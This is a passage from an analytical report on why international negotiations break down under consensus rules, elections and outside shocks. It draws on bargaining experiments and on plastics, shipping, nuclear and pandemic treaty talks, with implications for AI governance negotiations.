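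The Bilbao students could only make offers and vote. Agranov and Tergiman (2016) let players talk, and according to Miller and colleagues this removed the costly delays under unanimity and made the shares more equal. Talking carried no penalty in that experiment, but in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal, and groups under unanimity talked longer. Talk may therefore save some deals, but it uses up time, which is scarce on the last day of a conference.

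Delay can also be useful. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites a theoretical result by Eraslan and Merlo that a majority may settle too early when the pot to be shared is still growing. The Oxford experiment could not detect this mistake because its pot only shrank.

### Avoiding a disaster at an unknown point

Safety agreements often aim to avoid a loss that would hurt everyone, which might seem easier to agree on than dividing money. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how groups try to avoid such a loss in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, using 400 students in Magdeburg who played in groups of ten. Nobody had a veto. Each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, then privately decided how much to give.

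Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. For others, a computerised wheel picked it at the end from between 100 and 200.

Of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight avoided the loss. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, avoided it. When the threshold was uncertain, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss, and 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it.

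The reason is how much a player gets back from contributing one more chip. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 135 chips, the tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and save that player €15. Contributing then makes sense even for someone who cares only about money. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and each also receives €0.05 from the chip. The giver therefore gets back €0.20 from a chip that costs €1, while the ten players together get €2. The group would do best to contribute all 200 chips, but each player does better by leaving the expensive ones to others. If the total drops below 100, even the cheap chips cost more than they return to the giver.

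The students also fell further short of their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. With an uncertain threshold and a fixed loss, groups pledged about 158 chips on average but contributed 77. When they knew the threshold, nearly everyone gave at least what they had pledged. Two of those groups failed, each because one person gave far less than promised. A known threshold gives every participant a strong reason to contribute, but it also lets a single defector make the group fail.

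Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for groups to fail. By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. The results fit this prediction well. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report that no group avoided the loss when the range was 20 chips or more, but four in ten did when it was 10 chips.

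Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information could help groups that started out uncertain about how much they needed to contribute. They put 240 people at an Australian university into groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, players could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account, and they lost 90% of their remaining money if the final total missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of them received a surprise warning in round six that narrowed the range.

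Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% reached $120, compared with only 30% when the range stayed wide. The share was 40% among groups warned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and 70% among those warned that it lay between $108 and $132. With ten groups in each condition, even the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. The narrower warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game, but only two of those ten groups reached $132, which would have removed the risk entirely, even though that would have cost each player just $22.

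Governments negotiating over AI would face the same problem if they feared a dangerous level of capability but did not know where it was. They might all endorse the aim of staying below it and still do too little. But the experiments examined what players did after stating a common goal, and did not test whether one of them would block the goal. The players were also identical, so 15 chips each was an obvious fair share. States that had to bargain over who makes the more expensive contributions could run into the holdout problem again.

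### Waiting for the deadline

In the money-dividing games, each failed round cost the players something or put the whole deal at risk. When players lose nothing by waiting until a fixed deadline, they have less reason to settle early. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) had pairs bargain against a clock and found that agreements bunched just before time ran out, a pattern economists call the deadline effect. Changing the details of the bargaining affected this pattern much less than it affected the terms of the deals.

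A negotiator might wait until just before a deadline to make an offer because the other side then has no time to counter it. In a simple case, two people have ten minutes to divide £10 and get nothing if they run out of time. In the last seconds, one of them can ask for £8 and leave the other to choose between £2 and nothing. But if both wait to make that offer, or if one rejects £2 as unfair, they get nothing, even though either would have accepted £5. A chair who presents a final text overnight also leaves the parties little time to respond with changes, and risks ending the talks without an agreement that they would have accepted earlier.

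Other experiments fit this account. Fréchette and colleagues, whose work Miller and Vanberg review, found that first proposals failed more often when the money did not shrink between rounds. In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, groups of six had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of a threshold game. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, contributions peaked around the middle, dropped sharply and then rose again. The intermediate target modestly improved the groups' chances of reaching the final one. This suggests that interim deadlines can help if missing them carries a penalty, though the players were contributing to a common account, not bargaining over a text.

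The deadline effect also appears outside the laboratory. Williams (1983) found that 70% of the court cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and another 13% settled on the day of the trial. The parties to a lawsuit have more at stake than student subjects in experiments do.

### From students to governments

The laboratory groups used unanimity, whereas consensus lets a dissatisfied delegation stay silent. The students were also anonymous, while a delegation that objects alone may take the blame. For both reasons, the experiments probably overstate how often a dissatisfied participant would block a text. However, the bargaining groups were much smaller than a conference of 128 parties, and proposals failed more often in larger groups.

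The Oxford students earned about £10 on average and the Bilbao students about €12, so they lost little by rejecting an annoying offer. A government may have far more to lose, which should make it more careful. But the benefits of an AI agreement would be spread over many years and many people, and the officials who refuse it may not bear the losses themselves. The experiments do not show which of these effects is stronger.

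In the bargaining experiments, players changed groups between games so that they could not build a reputation, but governments meet the same partners for decades. A reputation for stubbornness might win concessions in later talks, or it might make others less willing to help, and we cannot tell which from experiments with strangers. Threshold uncertainty still reduced cooperation when the same six people played together for ten rounds, so that result does not depend on players meeting only once.

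Participants in the laboratory could not reopen talks once they had ended, but diplomats can stop the clock, as they did in Geneva, or meet again the next year. A government that expects another session has less reason to make its final offer now, which weakens the deadline effect, and it also loses less by refusing. The finding that agreements come late probably applies to diplomacy only where participants believe that the deadline is final, as in the Kennedy Round, when American negotiating authority was about to expire.

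Simulations could avoid some of these limits by using language-model agents as delegates. A researcher could run the same final night of talks a thousand times and change only the voting rule, which is impossible at a real conference. The results would show how those agents respond to the rule under their instructions, but governments might respond differently. The agents may also have learned how negotiations usually end in published accounts, including accounts of these experiments. Simulations are therefore better for finding weak points in a draft procedure than for estimating how likely a veto is.

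The finding most likely to hold for governments is that unanimity leads to more refusals than majority voting. It appeared in several designs, and the reason for it applies to states as well as students, since nobody can leave out a participant who has a veto. The size of the effect does not carry over to governments, because it depends on the details of the game. Across experiments by overlapping teams of researchers, the share of first proposals that passed under unanimity ranged from 30% to 74%. The result on unequal disagreement payments is also plausible for governments, and Miller and colleagues report similar results from their own earlier experiment, but states rarely know each other's alternatives as exactly as the students did.

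The players kept whatever they won and did not need approval from a parliament, party or ministry for their deals. The experiments therefore offer no evidence about how a government behaves when it wants an agreement but expects to lose the vote on it at home.

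## Studies of elections and changes of government

Unlike the students in the experiments, governments can lose office while they negotiate. A government may put off a painful concession until after an election. The other participants may hold back because they expect a rival party to win and undo the deal. Or a new government may take office when the text is nearly finished and refuse what its predecessor had accepted.

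An election can also make a deal easier to reach. Melnick and Smith (2023), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, point out that whoever makes an offer before an election can use it to influence the result. A foreign government that prefers the party in office therefore has a reason to offer generous terms.

### Agreements that a successor may reopen

A Conservative government took the United Kingdom into the European Economic Community in 1973. Labour promised in its February 1974 manifesto to seek a "fundamental re-negotiation". It won office and obtained concessions. In *Reelection and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018) modelled how the prospect of such a renegotiation affects the original talks.

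In one model, a foreign government offers a concession to a home government in return for joining a project, such as a climate agreement. The home government accepts or refuses. Voters then choose between two parties, one friendlier to the project than the other, and circumstances change unpredictably. The winner can keep the existing terms, ask for better ones or leave. If it asks for better terms and the foreign government refuses, the old terms stand, so the demand works only if the home government would leave without them. That threat is more believable from a party hostile to the project.

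If the talks do not influence who wins the election, the election does not affect whether the two governments sign. They sign whenever the project benefits them jointly in the period before the vote. A larger concession changes how they share the later gains but leaves the total the same. In this version of the model, the fear that a successor will reopen the deal is not enough reason to refuse it. Buisseret and Bernhardt note that the conditions for signing may change if the project has start-up costs, as an inspection system would.

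The result also changes if voters respond to the terms. Voters like a hostile party because it can get more from foreigners, but they worry that it will abandon a project they want to keep. The better the existing terms, the less voters need a tough negotiator, so a hostile government that wins a good deal hurts its own chances of re-election.

Suppose the foreign government values a project at 4. At home, the friendlier party values it at −1 and the hostile party at −3, so each wants a concession before it will take part. The median voter, whose choice decides the election, is equally likely to value the project at anything from −4 to 4. In the model, the hostile party wins with probability (6 − s)/8, where s is the concession in force on election day. With no deal, s is 0 and the hostile party has a 75% chance of winning. If it is in office and negotiates a concession of 3, just enough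 to offset its dislike of the project, its chance of re-election falls to 37.5%.

Before the election, the foreign government gains 4 from this deal and the home government loses 3, for a joint gain of 1. If the hostile party values another term at 4, it loses 1.5 from the drop in its chances. When the election is so near that the periods before and after it count equally, this loss exceeds the joint gain and the talks fail. A larger concession would not help, since it would lower the party's chances further. If the election is far enough away that the earlier period counts four times as much, the gain exceeds the loss and the two governments sign.

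When the friendlier party is in office, an approaching election has the opposite effect. The foreign government wants that party to win, and good terms help it do so. Shortly before the vote, the two governments may sign a deal that would not have been worth signing earlier, and the foreign government may concede more than it needs to.

Buisseret and Bernhardt also use the model to show that a more extreme opposition party can reduce what the foreign government concedes. An extreme party is less likely to win, so the foreign government has less reason to help the incumbent with a generous offer. This qualifies the idea from two-level games that tough domestic opponents strengthen a negotiator.

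Greece gives the model some support. In 2010 the centre-left PASOK government, with a majority of fewer than ten seats, negotiated a bailout with European institutions and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). PASOK lost 119 seats at the next election, and Syriza, a left-wing party that opposed the terms, came to power in January 2015 and reopened the talks. Syriza failed to get better terms but was still the largest party after the following election. Buisseret and Bernhardt suggest that voters who dislike the existing terms may keep a hostile party in office for the next round of talks. But Greek voters had many other reasons for their choices, and it is impossible to separate those reasons using evidence from one country.

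When the model is applied to AI, its weakest assumption is probably that voters know the terms and care about them. A bailout cuts pensions and wages, whereas few people would change their vote over a paragraph on autonomous weapons. If the offer barely affects election results, it also gives governments little electoral motive in the model. That motive would matter more for an AI agreement that closed data centres or eliminated jobs.

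### Why incumbents sign treaties that may not hold

Battaglini and Harstad (2020) explain in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* why an incumbent may want an agreement before an election but not want it to bind whoever wins. They call a treaty strong if every future government will comply with it, and weak if compliance depends on which party is in power.

In their model, cutting pollution costs a green party little and a brown party a lot, with the median voter in between. The party in office negotiates a treaty with a penalty for failing to cut pollution, and after the election the winner either complies or accepts the penalty. Suppose complying costs the green party 2, the median voter 4 and the brown party 6. The size of the penalty determines which party the treaty helps.

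| Penalty | Green party, if elected | Brown party, if elected | Median voter prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not comply | Does not comply | Neither |
| 3 | Complies | Does not comply | Brown party |
| 5 | Complies | Does not comply | Green party |
| 7 | Complies | Complies | Neither |

A penalty of 7 makes the treaty strong, but the parties would then behave identically, so the incumbent gains no votes from it. A green incumbent does better with a penalty of 5, because the median voter would rather pay 4 to comply than 5 for refusing, and only the green party will comply. A brown incumbent prefers a penalty of 3, which the median voter would rather pay than comply. If holding office is valuable enough, both kinds of incumbent choose a weak treaty, even when a strong one would be better for the two countries together.

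Incumbents also promise too much, because they know that a weak treaty may be only partly carried out and set a higher target to compensate. Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, uses another model of environmental agreements and finds that electoral pressure often forces a green incumbent to aim lower. Whether elections raise or lower ambition thus depends on how the theorist models them.

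The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, is an example of a government promising more than it could deliver. According to the working-paper version of Battaglini and Harstad (2016), the American delegation aimed until the final stages of the talks to return emissions to their 1990 level. Vice President Al Gore, who was preparing to run for president, then took charge and pushed the delegation to accept a 7% cut, which the Senate was unlikely to approve. President Clinton hoped that the 2000 elections would produce a friendlier Congress or a Gore presidency, but George W. Bush won, and the plan to ratify was dropped more than three years after the talks. The election calendar had encouraged the concession in the last days of the negotiations.

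Canada and Australia also changed course when their governments changed. In Canada, a Liberal government ratified Kyoto and a Conservative one withdrew in 2011. Australia's conservative government signed but delayed ratification, and Labor ratified within weeks of taking office in 2007. Battaglini and Harstad chose these cases to illustrate their theory, and the cases do not show whether a politician wanted votes or cared about the climate. Their best evidence on motive comes from another study, in which Hovi and colleagues interviewed 26 American and European participants in the Kyoto talks and concluded that the wish for a climate-friendly image was one of the most plausible explanations of the American position.

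The working paper also includes a preliminary statistical test. Among 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties from 1976 to 2001, democracies were more likely to sign within five years of a treaty's opening. Battaglini and Harstad also examined carbon dioxide emissions in 143 countries from 1960 to 2011 and seven air-pollution treaties. In a simple comparison, treaties appeared to reduce emissions more in democracies, contrary to the theory. The result reversed in the theory's favour once they controlled for fixed differences between countries. But even this result provides little evidence about election timing, because it compares democracies with other regimes, not governments facing an election soon with governments that have years left.

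If the theory holds for AI, an incumbent close to an election may accept an agreement but resist the inspections or penalties that would make it last. The likely result is a weaker agreement, which observers who count only breakdowns would miss.

### IMF loans negotiated near elections

Loans from the IMF are more useful for studying timing because governments negotiate many of them, some closer to an election than others. The fund lends to countries in financial trouble in return for reforms, many of which are unpopular. Rickard and Caraway (2014), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of National Elections*, collected data on the terms of the loan agreements, including the labour market changes each required. They found that governments used imminent elections to get more lenient terms, with less strict labour conditions in loans negotiated within six months before an election.

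Buisseret and Bernhardt cite this finding as consistent with their model. A lender may be lenient because harsh terms would help a more hostile party win. But it may also be lenient because it believes a government that says it cannot pass an unpopular reform before the vote, an explanation closer to Putnam's idea of a small win-set. The loan data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

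Governments also have some choice about when to ask for a loan. One with a mild financial problem might apply before an election, while one that expected harsh conditions would try to wait until afterward. Loans negotiated before elections would then have easier terms even if the fund ignored election dates. A government in a severe crisis cannot wait, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

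The finding applies only partly to talks under a consensus rule. The IMF can give one country easier terms without reopening its agreements with others, but such a concession in a treaty changes the text for everyone. A borrower also usually needs the money soon, whereas a government that dislikes a paragraph on AI may lose little by postponing the decision until after its election.

### The Law of the Sea reversal

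The clearest case of a new government reversing its predecessor late in the talks came at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea. The conference opened in 1973 to settle, in one treaty, how far coastal states' rights extend, how ships may pass through straits and who may mine the deep seabed. The participants agreed to seek consensus on the whole package and to vote only if that failed.

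By the end of 1980, the negotiators had a nearly complete draft and expected to finish the next year. But Ronald Reagan had won the American presidential election. In March 1981, days before the next session, his administration announced that it would review the entire text, and it replaced the leaders of the American delegation. The other governments could not finish the negotiations without knowing what the new administration wanted, so they lost most of a year.

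The administration accepted much of the draft, including the rules on navigation, which the US Navy valued. It objected to the part on seabed mining, which set up an international authority to control mining, required companies to share technology and limited production. In January 1982 Reagan said the United States would return to the talks and listed the changes it needed. Other governments offered some of them, such as protection for companies that had already invested in exploration, but the two sides did not reach agreement. In April 1982 the United States asked for a vote and voted against the convention, which the conference adopted by a large majority. In July, Reagan announced he would not sign it.

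The reversal shows how the package approach magnifies the effect of a change of government. American negotiators under earlier presidents had accepted the mining rules partly in exchange for the rules on navigation. The new administration wanted to keep the navigation rules without accepting the mining rules, but the developing countries regarded the two as one bargain. The conference could adopt the treaty by vote, so the United States could not block it.

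It is harder to say whether the election caused the refusal. Mining companies and some members of Congress had opposed the seabed rules before 1980, and a re-elected President Carter might also have failed to get the treaty through the Senate. Still, the new administration decided to reopen a nearly finished text. In 1994, governments rewrote the mining rules to meet many of the American objections and the convention came into force, but the United States has still not joined.

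### Reviews and withdrawals after a change of government

The second Trump administration also began with a review of American membership of every intergovernmental organisation, which the president had ordered by February 2025 (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). On 7 January 2026, he issued a memorandum on withdrawing from organisations, conventions and treaties (United Nations University, 2026).

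A longer record of withdrawals helps in judging how much a change of government matters. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 488 exits since 1914, a little over four a year. They describe exits as typically strategic and costly, and often temporary. States frequently leave because they want an organisation to change. A government that withdraws may therefore be more like a holdout than an opponent of the whole arrangement.

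The two researchers' earlier statistical work covered about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. It compared domestic politics, features of the organisations and relations between states as possible explanations. Withdrawals were linked most closely to diverging preferences among states and to earlier exits by others, and then to levels of democracy. Nationalism was not the main driver, though Choi disputed this in 2022 and found a larger role for it. These are correlations, and a change of government can cause a country's preferences to diverge, so the results do not rule out an effect of elections.

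Records of withdrawals may understate how often new governments obstruct unfinished agreements, because leaving an organisation is harder than blocking a text. A member that withdraws gives up influence and often has to serve a notice period, whereas a government can object on the last night of negotiations with a single statement. The records also omit governments that declined to sign.

A change of government may not explain every refusal to sign an AI agreement. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris AI declaration in February 2025 but signed the one in Delhi a year later. Since the president had not changed, the content of the texts or the administration's aims must explain at least part of the difference.

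### The election calendar to 2028

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 fell in the same month as the CCW review conference. Midterms decide the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, but the new Congress does not sit until January, and the president stays in office and continues to instruct the delegations. The vote therefore could not change which government set the American position in Geneva that month, although concern about voters might have influenced that government.

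A midterm affects ratification more directly. Because treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, either party could block a binding treaty on autonomous weapons even after a change of majority. Political declarations, such as those issued at AI summits, need no such vote. Administrations have also made larger commitments without one. Battaglini and Harstad note that the Obama administration treated the Paris climate accord as an executive agreement, which it believed did not require Senate approval. This avoids a domestic veto, but the next president can abandon the commitment more easily, as Trump did in 2017.

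The CCW's mandate on autonomous weapons runs to 2028, and the United States elects a president on 7 November of that year. Trump cannot run for a third term, so a new president is due to take office on 20 January 2029. If the treaty's parties leave the decision to a November meeting, as they did in 2026, the American delegation will represent an administration with about two months left. Its officials could accept a text without facing voters again, but other governments would have to guess whether the next president would honour it.

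If the negotiations finished in the middle of 2028, the last concessions would be made during the election campaign. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, whether this helped or hurt would depend on whether the party in office was friendlier to the agreement than its rival, and on whether voters noticed. Postponing the decision to 2029 would leave the text to a new administration, which might begin with a review, as Reagan's did. Finishing in 2027 would avoid most of these problems but leave less time to negotiate.

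With 128 parties, some government will be close to an election at any date. France, for example, chooses a president in the spring of 2027. Election timing matters most for countries whose participation the others consider essential, and not all of those have competitive elections. Russia has repeatedly blocked consensus, but its leaders face little risk of losing office at the polls. The election models are of little help in understanding a veto from such a government, and scheduling talks around US elections would not prevent one.

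## Disruption and outside shocks in plastics, shipping, nuclear and health talks

In recent years, talks on plastic pollution, shipping emissions, nuclear weapons and pandemics have also run into trouble for reasons other than elections. Governments fought over procedure, threatened weaker states, or disagreed about how a text should describe a war. The table compares the talks, with a separate row for each of the last two nuclear reviews.

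| Talks | Decision rule | Main objectors | What they did | Outside event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastics, 2022–2026 | Consensus in practice, because the voting rule is in dispute | Oil producers | Disputed the voting rule, then rejected limits on production | None that decided the result | Breakdown in 2024 and 2025; next round in March 2027 |
| Shipping, 2025–2026 | Two-thirds to adopt, simple majority to adjourn | United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers | Threats, then a motion to adjourn | New US administration | Postponement, then dilution |
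| Nuclear review, 2022 | Consensus by custom | Russia | Amendments on the last afternoon, then refusal | War in Ukraine | Breakdown |
| Nuclear review, 2026 | Consensus by custom | United States and Iran | Incompatible demands about one paragraph | War in Iran | Breakdown; next review in 2031 |
| Pandemics, 2021–2025 | Two-thirds, though delegates sought consensus | Richer and poorer states, against each other | Held out over vaccines and virus samples; the United States left | Covid-19; new US administration | Missed the 2024 deadline; adoption in May 2025 without a key annex |

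### A voting rule left in brackets

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly called for a legally binding treaty covering plastic from production to disposal, as EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution* recounts. The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, which is standard in UN negotiations. At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia challenged that rule with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China, and refused to continue until the others put it in square brackets. Delegates spent two of their five days on the dispute, according to Dialogue Earth's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* They then bracketed the rule and added a note that the question was still open.

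The plastics treaty committee never returned to the question of whether it could vote. Nobody could be sure that a vote on the treaty would be valid, so the committee worked as if it needed consensus, which gave a small group of oil producers a veto that no rule provided. To keep that veto, the group only had to leave the voting question unsettled, as oil producers had already done in the UN climate talks, where the voting rule has been in brackets, without agreement, since 1991.

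Objecting at that stage also carried little risk, because a dispute over procedure in the second session attracts much less attention than a refusal to accept a finished treaty. By the time the missing rule began to matter, its supporters would have had to reopen the dispute with only days left.

The plastics treaty talks were supposed to finish in Busan in late 2024, but that session ended without a deal, and so did another in Geneva in August 2025. Most countries wanted the treaty to limit plastic production, while the oil producers wanted it to deal mainly with waste. A day before the Geneva session was due to end, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso, presented a draft without production limits, and many supporters of a strong treaty rejected it. He issued a revision overnight, after the deadline, but neither side would accept it as a basis for agreement. He resigned in October.

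David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Dialogue Earth that the plastics talks needed a voting rule, making the same case that Caughley made for the CCW. But supporters of production limits might not have won a vote. In Busan, just over 100 countries backed Panama's proposal for a production target. If all 184 countries in the talks had voted, a two-thirds majority would have required 123. A voting rule might therefore have produced a treaty stronger than the Geneva draft but still without a limit on production.

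In February 2026, the plastics treaty committee voted to choose a new chair. Kuwait, Iran and Russia asked for more time to find a candidate everyone could accept, and other delegations accused them of stalling. After hours of talks, the 156 countries present elected Julio Cordano of Chile in two rounds. Campaigners quoted in *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks* (Millard, 2026) said the treaty had "escaped the consensus trap". But the election did not settle whether the committee can also adopt a treaty by vote.

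Cordano has since relied on informal meetings of delegation heads. The September 2026 meeting in Bangkok excluded observers and the press, according to Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026). Campaigners complain that his new negotiating document weakens key measures, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). In the spring, officials expected formal talks to resume later in 2026, but they are now scheduled for March 2027. Cordano thinks a deal is possible then, according to the headline of CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

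### A majority votes to wait

The shipping talks stalled even though they had the voting rule that the plastics talks lacked. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a "net-zero framework". It would set two tiers of limits on the emissions intensity of ships' fuel from 2028. Owners of ships that missed the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would help developing countries switch to cleaner shipping. To take effect, the framework had to be adopted as an amendment to the treaty on pollution from ships. That required the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, so no single government could veto it.

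A week before the vote on adoption in October 2025, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with port fees, visa restrictions for ships' crews and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning the session for a year, and a majority agreed, including some governments that had supported the framework in April. The opponents could also have defeated the framework outright with just over a third of the votes. Hesitant governments probably found it easier to support a delay, because they did not have to say they opposed the framework.

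Threats can work in a vote even against states that badly want the agreement. Suppose a small state would gain 10 from the framework but lose 2 to American penalties if it voted in favour. If its vote were certain to decide the result, it would accept the penalties. But if its vote has only a one-in-twenty chance of deciding the result, voting in favour brings an average gain of 0.5 and a loss of 2. The state therefore votes to wait, and if enough others do the same, they all miss out on the gain of 10. Supporters could change this calculation by promising to share the cost of any penalties.

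Many governments also had their own doubts about the framework, so the threats may not have decided the result. Thomas Kazakos, head of the International Chamber of Shipping, an industry body, said in May 2026 that many member states still could not adopt global rules without further adjustments, according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026). Still, majority voting forced the opponents to win over dozens of governments, whereas under consensus they would not have needed to threaten anyone.

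The year of delay gave opponents more chances to object. In September 2026, observers of the closed talks estimated that at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*, 2026). But in November, a working group could not adopt a summary of its own informal talks because some states objected to giving the summary formal status (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026). Several delegations also argued that compulsory payments fell outside the pollution treaty.

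The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for resuming the adjourned session and voting. On the first morning of that week's committee meeting, it gave the day to the committee instead, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported. The committee then approved an outline for a weaker set of measures. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two tiers of limits with a single tier that later splits in two, without setting the limits or the date of the split. Ship owners could also invest in clean-shipping projects and keep the returns, whereas the original framework would have made them pay into a fund.

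These measures cannot start before 2029, two years later than planned. The next talks are in April 2027, and any substantive change to the legal text has to circulate for six months before adoption. If delegates changed it in April, they could not adopt it before October. An objector can therefore delay the measures by obtaining a substantive amendment, even one that its supporters regard as an improvement. Tonga warned in a statement attached to the outline that the outline merely delayed "the major fights til the next session". Schuler (2026) notes in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that the original framework technically remains available, but he considers it increasingly unlikely to be adopted unchanged.

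If the observers' estimate was right, the supporters could perhaps have won a vote in December. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, did not want another divisive vote, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). After adopting the framework, governments would still have to write guidelines and organise certification and inspections. Under Maggi and Morelli's model, one possible reason for such caution is that outvoted governments with large fleets or ports might not cooperate with the inspections.

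### How wars entered the nuclear reviews

Parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review how well they have kept its promises on disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian nuclear energy. A war that involves nuclear facilities falls within that review, so the conference president cannot easily rule it out of order. But governments that are at war with each other, or that support opposite sides, then have to agree on how to describe it.

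In 2022 Russian troops were occupying Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe. The Arms Control Association's *UN Member State Reactions at the Close of the 2022 NPT Review* records that Russia rejected the review conference's 35-page final document because of two paragraphs on safety at the plant. A Russian delegate had warned in committee eight days earlier that any paragraph about Ukraine, however neutral, would make consensus impossible. Other delegations kept the paragraphs in, and one late draft briefly included a direct demand that Russia return the plant to Ukraine.

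Mukhatzhanova (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, reports that in the last two days governments with complaints about other parts of the draft negotiated changes with the conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina. Russia apparently did not seek such talks, and the text on Ukraine hardly changed, so many delegates assumed Russia had accepted it. On the last afternoon, too late for negotiation, Russia submitted a list of amendments.

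Mukhatzhanova thinks Russia decided early that it would never accept a text mentioning Ukraine, then waited for another government to reject the document first, but none had done so by the last morning. If she is right, Russia objected late because it did not want to object alone, rather than to extract a concession. Her account draws on the remarks of diplomats in the negotiating rooms, and Russian officials may remember events differently.

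The conference might also have failed without the war. Zlauvinen had considered its chances "very slim" even beforehand, according to UN News' *UN chief disappointed nuclear treaty conference ends without consensus* (2022). But Mukhatzhanova reports that every party except Russia was ready to accept the document. The United States and Egypt had settled the dispute that caused the 2015 conference to fail, which was over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The war seems to have decided the result in 2022, unless some delegations agreed to the text only because they expected Russia to reject it.

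The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid a repeat. He circulated a draft early to leave more time for bargaining, and gradually cut it from 13 pages to eight. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that in the last round he removed a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons and another on safety at Zaporizhzhia, apparently to satisfy Russia. European states, Japan and South Korea were unhappy with these cuts. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) notes that the shorter text also dropped a passage on keeping human control over nuclear weapons. This passage was one of the few parts of the first draft that directly concerned AI.

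Viet could not settle the last dispute by cutting text. The United States and Israel had started bombing Iran on 28 February, two months before the conference opened. The final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran, so deleting the sentence would have lost US support. Iran refused to accept the sentence and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites.

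Viet could still have put one version to the meeting and made the other side object in public. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes this as one of the president's strongest tools. Instead, Viet announced that there was no agreement. He told reporters afterwards that he had never asked for a decision, so nobody had blocked consensus. He said he wanted to stay neutral.

As a result, each government could blame the other. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the draft and that Iran had held the treaty's members "hostage", while Iran accused the United States and its allies of misusing the conference. Putting the draft forward would have shown who would refuse it, but might not have saved it, since public isolation did not stop Russia from blocking consensus in 2022.

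The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. China objected that delegates could not pick parts out of a package, and Russia also opposed the idea. Viet then dropped it. Zlauvinen had managed something similar in 2022, when the parties set up a working group on the same subject even though their main document had failed.

Both the Iran war and the nuclear powers obstructed agreement in 2026. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty, despite their quarrels, worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) likewise blames both the war and the nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. Each cut Viet made to win over one government gave the others less reason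 to defend the document. By the last day, according to Elbahtimy, many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the weakened text passed.

*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that reviews should not focus on such issues. That approach might work when most governments are content to leave a dispute aside, but in 2026 the United States insisted on a text that named Iran.

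### An objector that leaves

The pandemic talks lost a major participant before the final stage. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating in 2021 and were supposed to finish by May 2024. They missed that deadline, largely because poorer countries wanted guaranteed access to vaccines in return for sharing samples of dangerous viruses, and richer countries with large drug companies resisted. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, extended the talks by up to a year.

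On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop taking part in the talks on a pandemic agreement. The other governments completed the text in April, and the Assembly adopted it in May. Slovakia had demanded a vote in committee, where 124 countries supported the agreement, 11 abstained and none voted against.

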